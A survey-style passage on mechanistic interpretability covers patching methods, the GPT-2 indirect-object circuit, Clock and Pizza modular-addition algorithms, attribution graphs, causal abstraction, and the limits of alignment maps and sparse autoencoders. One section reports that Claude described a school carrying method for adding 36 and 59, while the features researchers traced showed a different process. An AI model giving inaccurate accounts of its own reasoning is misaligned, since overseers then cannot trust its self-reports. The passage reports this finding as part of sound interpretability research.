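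Researchers call the run with the behavior they want to explain "clean" and the other one "corrupted". Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary, and putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a neuron fires only if it gets a signal from both head A and head B. Corrupting either head stops the neuron from firing, so the first test identifies both heads. Restoring one head alone doesn't make it fire, so the second test identifies neither. If a signal from either head is enough, the first test identifies neither, because the uncorrupted head still makes the neuron fire, and the second test identifies both.

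Path patching is a refinement in which the change reaches only one chosen later component. This lets researchers tell whether A affects the output directly or through B. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring the effect can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Names in GPT-2

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure would find it:

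1. List the names so far: Mary, John, John.
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the test sentences, which came from 15 templates. The team measured how strongly it favored the right name using logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35 to 1.

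Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backward. They used path patching with sentences that contained three unrelated names, and looked for heads whose replacement shrank the logit difference. Then they looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Where the heads attend in the example | What they do |
|---|---|---|
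| Previous token heads | From "went" to the first "John" | Copy information about a name to the next word |
| Duplicate token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | From the last word to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
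| Name movers | From the last word to "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | From the last word to the names | Lower the probability of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Varies | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The circuit includes details that the three-step procedure does not specify. For example, the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on a name's position rather than the name itself. When the team altered the signal about where the first "John" appeared, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping the position had little effect.

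To measure faithfulness, they replaced the activations of attention heads outside the circuit with averages. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit accounted for 87% of the original difference. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team left all the MLPs running, and GPT-2 couldn't do the task without the ones after the first layer. A cruder circuit with no backup or negative heads also came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

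When the team removed all the name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They therefore added a stricter test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the resulting logit differences. For random choices of heads, the two results were close. But a worst-case search found sets of heads for which they differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. So the circuit correctly describes the main routes, but it fails to predict the effect of removing some combinations of its own heads.

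Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit could predict GPT-2's behavior on new sentences. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, GPT-2 ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. The team had predicted the increase in errors from the circuit, though they admit that someone could have thought of the test without it.

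The three-step procedure actually predicts something worse than confusion. If both names occur twice, step 2 discards both and leaves nothing to output. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the model and the isolated circuit on such sentences:

| Occurrences of "Mary" | Logit difference, model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
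|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model still favored the right name, and the circuit meant to explain it favored that name even more strongly. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test a circuit. They isolate the circuit by blanking out every connection outside it, and in this circuit the only word still connected to the duplicate-detecting heads is the second "John". Those heads can then detect only that "John" is repeated, however often "Mary" occurs, so the test itself pushes the circuit toward the right name.

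When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the longer sentences, they found all the same heads, with 92% and 85% of the connections in common. GPT-2 evidently reuses these parts quite widely, but the three-step procedure describes what they do only on the original kind of sentence. Even on those sentences, averaging over inputs obscures large errors. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found ordinary inputs on which the circuit's output differed greatly from the model's, including a pattern of failures in romantic contexts.

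### Addition on a circle

A complete explanation is easier to define for arithmetic. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

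The team then worked out how the trained network adds. Place the numbers from 0 to $P-1$ around a circle, with the number $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/P$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. Adding numbers now amounts to adding angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. The network doesn't store the angles themselves, only their cosines and sines. It can still find the cosine and sine of the sum with two identities from school trigonometry:

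$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

It then has to compare this result with every possible answer $c$, for which it uses a third identity:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

The left side reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The values of $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ don't depend on the input, so the network can store them in its output weights.

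A clock face gives a small example, with $P = 12$, $k = 1$ and 30 degrees per hour. To add 8 and 7, start with the angles 240° and 210°:

$$\cos w(8+7) = (-0.5)(-0.866) - (-0.866)(-0.5) = 0$$
$$\sin w(8+7) = (-0.866)(-0.866) + (-0.5)(-0.5) = 1$$

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock. The score for each $c$ is $0 \cdot \cos wc + 1 \cdot \sin wc$, which is 1 for 3, 0.87 for 2 and 4, and $-1$ for 9. The answer with the largest score is 3, which is correct because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

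With 113 numbers on a single circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, where the right answer scores 1. But if all five circles count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the right answer 5.

Nanda and colleagues checked their explanation against the network's weights and tested it with interventions. The output weights matched the ten directions that the algorithm needs, one cosine and one sine for each of five frequencies, with an error below 0.55%. When they replaced the network's outputs with a weighted sum of the five cosine waves, the error on new pairs fell. Removing the five frequencies left the network guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The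 explanation correctly predicted the effects of these interventions across the whole task, which makes it much better than the one for names by the standards of Woodward and the mechanists.

However, this explanation applies to that network, not to everything that adds modulo a number. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. An ordinary transformer used the algorithm above, the "Clock". A network with constant attention, which always mixes the two inputs in the same proportions, used a different algorithm, the "Pizza".

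Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The Pizza network then takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 7 is $(-0.683, -0.683)$, and the midpoint of 1 and 2 is $(0.683, 0.683)$. These are on opposite sides of the center but on the same diagonal line, as is the midpoint of any other pair whose sum leaves a remainder of 3. Each answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find which line is nearest, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. The score for $c$ works out as

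$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other, and the second is the Clock's score. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the center of the clock, although their sums differ. A Pizza network with one circle should therefore fail when the numbers are nearly opposite, unlike a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues tested this by leaving each network only one of its circles. The accuracy of the network with constant attention fell to zero at particular differences between $a$ and $b$, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The Pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

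So two networks can produce the same sums from the same data in different ways, and the description of each network's internals correctly predicts how it breaks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such circuits still share a more abstract algorithm.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a network that generates images used the same trigonometric identities to add numbers that it received as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that multiplication long seemed to involve every frequency at once because researchers were using the wrong coordinates. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$, their product is $3^5 = 5$, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Multiplying numbers thus becomes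 adding exponents. Once researchers arrange the numbers by exponent, the network's frequencies become sparse again and its algorithm is a form of the Clock, which suggests that a network may look uninterpretable only because researchers haven't found the right description.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A commercial language model is far too large to analyze this way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method that doesn't require a hypothesis in advance. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method in detail.

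Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers don't trace neurons. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reproduces the output of the model's MLPs from a few active features. In their version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to every later layer. The reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

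where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the features at layer $\ell'$ and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains their effects on layer $\ell$. For Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active at each token. The model with these features in place of its MLPs is the replacement model.

To study one prompt, the researchers keep the original model's attention weights fixed and add "error nodes", which make up the difference between the original and the reconstruction. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the output, which gives them an attribution graph. They prune the graph to its most influential parts, group similar features by hand and label them. The error nodes guarantee that the graph reproduces the model's output exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. The researchers have to test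 it by intervening on the original model.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph has two main paths. In the first, which estimates the size of the answer, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which computes the last digit, a feature for numbers ending in 6 and a feature for numbers ending in 9 activate one that combines them, as in a memorized addition table, to produce a last digit of 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

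If the paths are separate, disturbing the last digit should not change the answer's approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model's answer became 98. The tens digit was still 9, and the final 8 would be consistent with the model adding 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The graph correctly predicted which digit would change, but not always its new value.

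The feature that combines 6 and 9 was also active in text without sums, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so volume 36 belongs to 1995, and predicting the year requires addition. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is probably the study's best evidence that its explanations generalize, because the intervention had the effect they expected in a setting quite unlike the original.

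The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. When the researchers traced the features for this longer prompt, they found the same two paths and no sign of the school method. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of that method, even when its answer is right.

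The replacement model is far from an exact copy of the original. For Haiku, the reconstruction had a normalized error of 21.7%. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the researchers replaced the MLPs with features, left out the error nodes, and ran the whole network on prompts where the original model predicted the correct token but gave it a probability below 80%. The two models agreed on the most likely next token only half the time. Interventions also had different effects in the graph's version of the model and in the original. One layer after a change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer.

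Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The case studies show that certain mechanisms exist in Claude, but they can't show how much of its behavior those mechanisms produce. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved there.

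### Results from 2026

Other groups can now repeat this work. On Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organizations describe replicating and extending attribution graphs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides open software for making these graphs and tests it on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. It reports a replacement score of about 0.8, which is roughly the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace to the input through features alone. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a better way of dividing active features among the layers raised this score from 0.577 to 0.617 on the same 100 prompts. The two studies used different settings, so their scores aren't comparable.

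A high replacement score doesn't guarantee that the replacement behaves like the original model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstructing a model's MLP outputs from replacing the whole model, and treats the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction. To explain the model's behavior, a replacement running alone should give the same outputs as the model, and interventions should have the same effects on both.

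Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tested predictions of this kind. When a model was asked what color grass is, the researchers found two features that seemed almost identical. Both responded to the word "green" and promoted words for green, but only one of them changed the answer to "red" when suppressed. The other was mostly connected to features for the numerical color codes used in programming. The researchers therefore predicted that suppressing it would affect the answer to a question about the code for green. When they suppressed it, the answer changed to the code for blue.

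The advantage was smaller in a test on ten groups of similar features. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing, it scored 0.457 when given only examples of text that activated each feature, 0.381 when also given the feature's connections, and 0.355 when given all the information. Knowing the circuit helped, but the examples alone were hardly better than guessing. This should make readers cautious about any graph whose labels come from such examples and that nobody has tested with interventions.

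Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test of generalization in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A, B, C, D, A, B, C and has to predict D. They used common tokens in some versions of the task and rare ones in others, and ran an automated circuit search three times in each condition, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections, which might suggest that the models copy rare and common tokens in different ways.

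As far as the team could tell, the different circuits don't reflect different mechanisms. Connections that the search had found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most conditions shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the team swapped activations between conditions, the models still worked. A separate check on small networks that used two different rules showed that the method could detect such a difference. The result supports the claim that the mechanism generalizes, but it weakens the case for treating a single circuit diagram as *the* mechanism, because another run of the same search can produce a different diagram.

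Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of scoring circuits overstates their accuracy. Researchers often keep all the outgoing connections of each selected component, including connections the search had rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Finding circuits has become faster. *MechRL* (2026) trained a single program to find circuits for twelve behaviors, and the program then found faithful circuits for behaviors outside its training without a new search. However, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods average over all the examples of a task and return one circuit, without checking whether the model handles all the examples the same way. No one knows what proportion of a model's behaviors these methods can explain. *Feature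 Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes one project that aimed to find circuits on a large scale but had not yet evaluated most of the circuits it found.

### Why the circuit is there

Even a perfect circuit would not explain why the network learned to compute its outputs that way, which people often want to know. The trigonometric circuit shows how a network adds modulo 113, but not why the network came to use trigonometry when it had already memorized every answer in its training data. Researchers can't answer that from the finished network, because the answer lies in how it was trained.

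To find out, Nanda and colleagues measured the network's error throughout training, both with only the circuit's five important frequencies and with those five removed. They found three phases. First, the network memorized the training pairs. Then the trigonometric circuit gradually formed alongside the memorized answers, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Finally, the memorized answers faded, and accuracy on new pairs jumped only then. Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that constantly shrinks the network's parameters, caused this last phase. Without any such pressure, the network never grokked.

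In Norvig's terms, the network began with a table of handshakes and ended up with a formula, because training penalized large parameters. That penalty works here somewhat like the penalty for long hypotheses that Katzir finds missing from the training of language models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the same case to show that interpretability can reveal how networks learn algorithms as well as how they carry them out. In the experiments on the Clock and the Pizza, the architecture partly explains which algorithm a network learns. The Clock has to multiply a number that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, which attention makes easy, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which simple neurons can compute.

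*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, classifies explanations by level of organization, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalization, and applies the scheme to current work on grokking. The scheme allows for both circuits and training histories as explanations. They differ in temporal scope, so both can be correct, and neither can replace the other.

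Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want a general theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. In its simplest form, training follows a known equation,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $L$ is the error on the training data, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Researchers can record every quantity in it, which few other sciences can say of their subject. The difficulty is that billions of parameters change together. Simon and colleagues therefore look for laws about averages and other coarse statistics, such as how performance improves as models grow.

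Such laws might explain why networks of many kinds learn similar representations, but they are less likely to explain why GPT-2 small has eight backup name movers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these heads exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, so the rest must learn to work without them. Patching GPT-2 can't confirm this, so researchers would have to train a similar model without dropout and see whether the backup heads still appear.

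## Whether one network supports many incompatible explanations

Two descriptions of a network can both be correct if one is more detailed than the other. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls two explanations incompatible only if they explain the same behavior with the same kind of simplification but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

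Two different algorithms can produce the same subject-verb agreement. Algorithm A stores the subject's number and picks the verb that matches it. Algorithm B stores whether the subject and the nearest noun have the same number. If they do, it picks the verb that matches the nearest noun; otherwise it picks the other one. For "The keys to the cabinet", A stores "plural", B stores "different", and both choose "are". They choose the same verb for every sentence of this kind, so no grammar test can distinguish them.

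An intervention can distinguish the two algorithms. We can run both on "The keys to the cabinet", but replace each algorithm's stored value with the one it stores for "The keys to the cabinets". Algorithm A, which stores the subject's number, still has "plural" and chooses "are". Algorithm B, which stores whether the two nouns match in number, now has "same", and since "cabinet" is singular, it chooses "is". Researchers could make this swap in a network and see which verb it produces, but they would first have to find where the network stores its variable, and how they search can affect the result.

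### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

Causal abstraction is a precise version of the claim that a network implements an algorithm. Let $N$ be the network, $A$ the algorithm, and $\tau$ a function that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. In the definition that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, $A$ is a causal abstraction of $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$,

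$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = A_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate first and then intervene on the algorithm. Both sides must give the same state.

In practice, researchers use activation patching to swap in values from a source input $s$ while the network runs on a base input $b$, and make the same swaps in the algorithm. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

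$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[N_{s_j \to b_j} = A_{s_j \to b_j}\big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't.

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers also need an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that turns an activation $h$ into another list of the same length, $z = \phi(h)$, in which particular entries correspond to the algorithm's variables. To make a swap, they apply $\phi$ to both activations, copy the chosen entries from source to base, and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to the edited base.

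Geiger and colleagues use a network of two neurons to show why the map $\phi$ matters. The network computes whether two statements are both true. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the resulting numbers, and outputs "true" if the sum is above 1.8. The inputs $(0, 1)$, for false and true, become $(-0.34, 0.94)$, and $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0.60, 1.28)$. The obvious algorithm stores each input in its own variable. If we run it on $(0, 1)$ but take the first variable from $(1, 1)$, its output changes to "true". If we make the same swap with the network's first neuron, the sum is $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$ and the output is still "false", so the algorithm seems to be the wrong description of the network. But if $\phi$ rotates the neurons' values back by 20 degrees, it recovers the original inputs, and every swap of those gives the same output as the algorithm.

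### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search to find such maps automatically. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, use its simplest form, which swaps along a single direction $a$ of length 1. If $b$ and $s$ now stand for the activations on the base and source sentences, the new activation is

$$b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

Take $b = (1, 2)$, $s = (5, 2)$ and $a = (0.6, 0.8)$. The readings along $a$ are $b \cdot a = 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$ and $s \cdot a = 3 + 1.6 = 4.6$, a difference of 2.4. The new activation is therefore

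$$(1, 2) + 2.4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.44, 3.92)$$

Its reading along $a$ is 4.6, as in the source. At right angles to $a$, nothing has changed.

To find $a$, researchers keep the network's parameters fixed, start with a random direction, and adjust it until swaps along it make the source's verb as probable as possible. For a variable that needs several directions, they rotate the whole activation, swap some of the new coordinates and rotate back. This search optimizes for a change in the network's output, unlike training a probe to predict a label from an activation.

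The method achieved 100% accuracy on a network that Geiger and colleagues had trained to compare two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and the algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. The method also achieved 100% on a language model that predicted whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by one word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The proposed variable for that task was whether the first word implies the second. But on closer inspection, the team found that the swapped part of the activation held the identities of the two words, not the relation between them.

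So even a perfect score may not establish what a network represents. Yet *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) says that high accuracy means the network faithfully implements the hypothesis, which is how researchers commonly interpret it.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require $\phi$ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, the definition rules out almost nothing. They make five assumptions:

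1. Someone could number all the possible inputs, as is true of finite strings of text.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activations, at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

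Given these assumptions, a perfect alignment map exists between the network and any algorithm for the task.

The proof works because the map itself can carry out the algorithm. By the second assumption, an activation identifies the sentence that produced it, so the map can work like a lookup table that lists, for each sentence, the value of the algorithm's variable and whatever else the algorithm needs. A swap creates a new combination of entries, and the algorithm specifies a verb for that combination. By the third assumption, some activation produces that verb, so we can build the map to translate the combination into that activation.

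We would build one map for algorithm A, under which the swap from "The keys to the cabinets" leads to an activation that produces "are", and another for algorithm B, under which it leads to one that produces "is". Both algorithms would then pass every test, even though neither map has to reflect how the network normally chooses a verb. This resembles the earlier argument that a perfect probe would always succeed, and Tiago Pimentel is an author of both papers.

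The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random starting parameters, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice. The fifth excludes algorithms that give different answers from the network in ordinary use, so the conclusion is narrower than the slogan "any network, any algorithm" suggests.

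### Perfect scores on random networks

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn maps from data. They compared rotations with nonlinear maps, which they built from reversible neural networks of various sizes.

On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations were much less accurate at the third layer than at earlier ones, but a nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every layer. Whether the network still seemed to keep the two comparisons separate at the third layer therefore depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on networks with random parameters. However, for an algorithm that just stores the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. The team suspects that its reversible networks were too small to find it.

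Sutter and colleagues then tested the task of naming the indirect object, for which Wang and colleagues had found a circuit in GPT-2. A typical prompt is "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Here the order is ABBA, so it outputs the first name, Juana. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, they reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, and the map must have learned the task itself.

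Training affected how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect before, during and after that point. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and rotations came close only for the fully trained model, roughly keeping pace with the model's own accuracy. This is the best evidence in the study that an alignment can reflect something the network has learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the intuition that simpler maps are more truthful. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they too may learn part of the task.

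The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers may miss variables a network encodes nonlinearly if they allow only linear maps, but will find whatever they look for if they allow any map.

### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

Rival explanations can also arise without elaborate maps. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by looking for the first without the second and the second without the first.

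The network was small enough for the team to try every possible circuit, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's activations were consistent with an average of 535.8 ways of labeling its neurons as logic gates, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total. The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could hold their variables. Both algorithms reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, and the team found 159 perfect mappings in total.

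Larger networks had more explanations. When the team increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation, and preferring the simplest did not narrow the choice to one.

The largest counts overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues counted a circuit as perfect if it computed XOR after they removed the rest of the network, whether or not the whole network relied on it, so some of the 85 may be backup routes or include unused connections. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they passed tests by intervention. But XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves few ways for two explanations to differ. When the team trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four. A language model performs far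 more tasks than that, so it may support fewer competing explanations. However, in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders let researchers look for variables without proposing an algorithm first. The idea behind them is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. It can do so by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap, because only a few features are active at a time. The autoencoder tries to recover these directions from the activations. Leaving out a constant, it computes

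$$z = f(Wh + c), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_j z_j d_j$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $d_j$ is its direction, and $f$ sets most strengths to zero. In the standard version, training minimizes

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction $\hat{h}$, and the second penalizes active features. Researchers then look at the text that activates each feature and try to describe what the feature responds to.

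In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random parameters. A separate language model described each autoencoder feature. To test the descriptions, the team gave the same language model passages with certain words marked and asked whether the marks fitted the description. A good description should let it answer correctly. The trained and random versions of the largest Pythia model had similar scores, but the gap was wider for the smallest models.

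A random network can have describable features because it still processes a given word consistently. The word "serendipitous" always starts with the same vector, so a feature can respond only to that word, which makes the feature easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave words a new random vector at every occurrence, the scores fell almost to chance. The usual score doesn't measure a difference they found between the trained and random models. In the later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words, which didn't happen in the random models.

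Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept them close to random values during training. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On a test of how precisely researchers could edit the model's behavior by intervening on features, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. So quite different lists of features can pass the same tests on one network.

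### Restricting the map

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't use. This weakens the obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues, which is to allow only linear maps, for the same reason that researchers prefer linear probes.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is $-3$ if the subject is "man" and $3$ if it is "woman", and no later layer uses it. The second determines the verb, which is singular if the entry is negative and plural if it is positive. Both nouns are singular, so their activations are $(-3, -1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Suppose we swap along the diagonal $a = (0.71, 0.71)$, with "man" as the base and "woman" as the source. The formula for distributed alignment search gives $(0, 2)$, and the verb becomes plural. The two activations differ only in the first entry, but swapping along the diagonal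 changes both entries. Nothing in the network connects gender to verbs, yet the result looks as if the network makes verbs plural after feminine nouns.

The team found such "parasite features" in real models. In Pythia-1b, they learned a map under which the subject's gender controlled the verb's number. No researcher would believe that result, but their other example is more worrying because it is more plausible. Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right, and results on a benchmark had suggested that it might store whether to carry a 1. If so, swapping "no carry" into $27 + 64$ should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found one that worked well on new sums. When the team deleted the two dimensions involved, the model still got 98.8% right, so it hardly needed them, although other components may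 have compensated for the loss.

These cases also suggest checking whether a swap moves an activation to where the network would normally put it. In ordinary number agreement, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. With the parasite features, the two groups of sentences differed along one direction, but the output changed along a perpendicular one.

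### Controls and new inputs

Another reply is to measure how much a method can achieve when there is nothing to find. Arora and colleagues adapted the control tasks used for probes to test whether each method could make a model produce arbitrary outputs. They scored each method by how far its swaps shifted the log odds from the base input's word to the source input's. Averaged over 29 grammar tasks in Pythia-1b, distributed alignment search scored 10.74 and a direction from a linear probe scored 3.66. After they adjusted for the control tasks, the scores were 3.34 and 4.24. Most of distributed alignment search's advantage had come from its ability to force outputs on the model. Random networks can also serve as a control, as Heap and colleagues recommend for autoencoders.

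A map that works like a lookup table is less likely to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map that had worked well on the indirect-object task failed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure for carrying in four-digit addition. The learned swap covered about half of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, but gave the predicted answer on only 1.6% of new problems in one version of the model and 12.5% in another.

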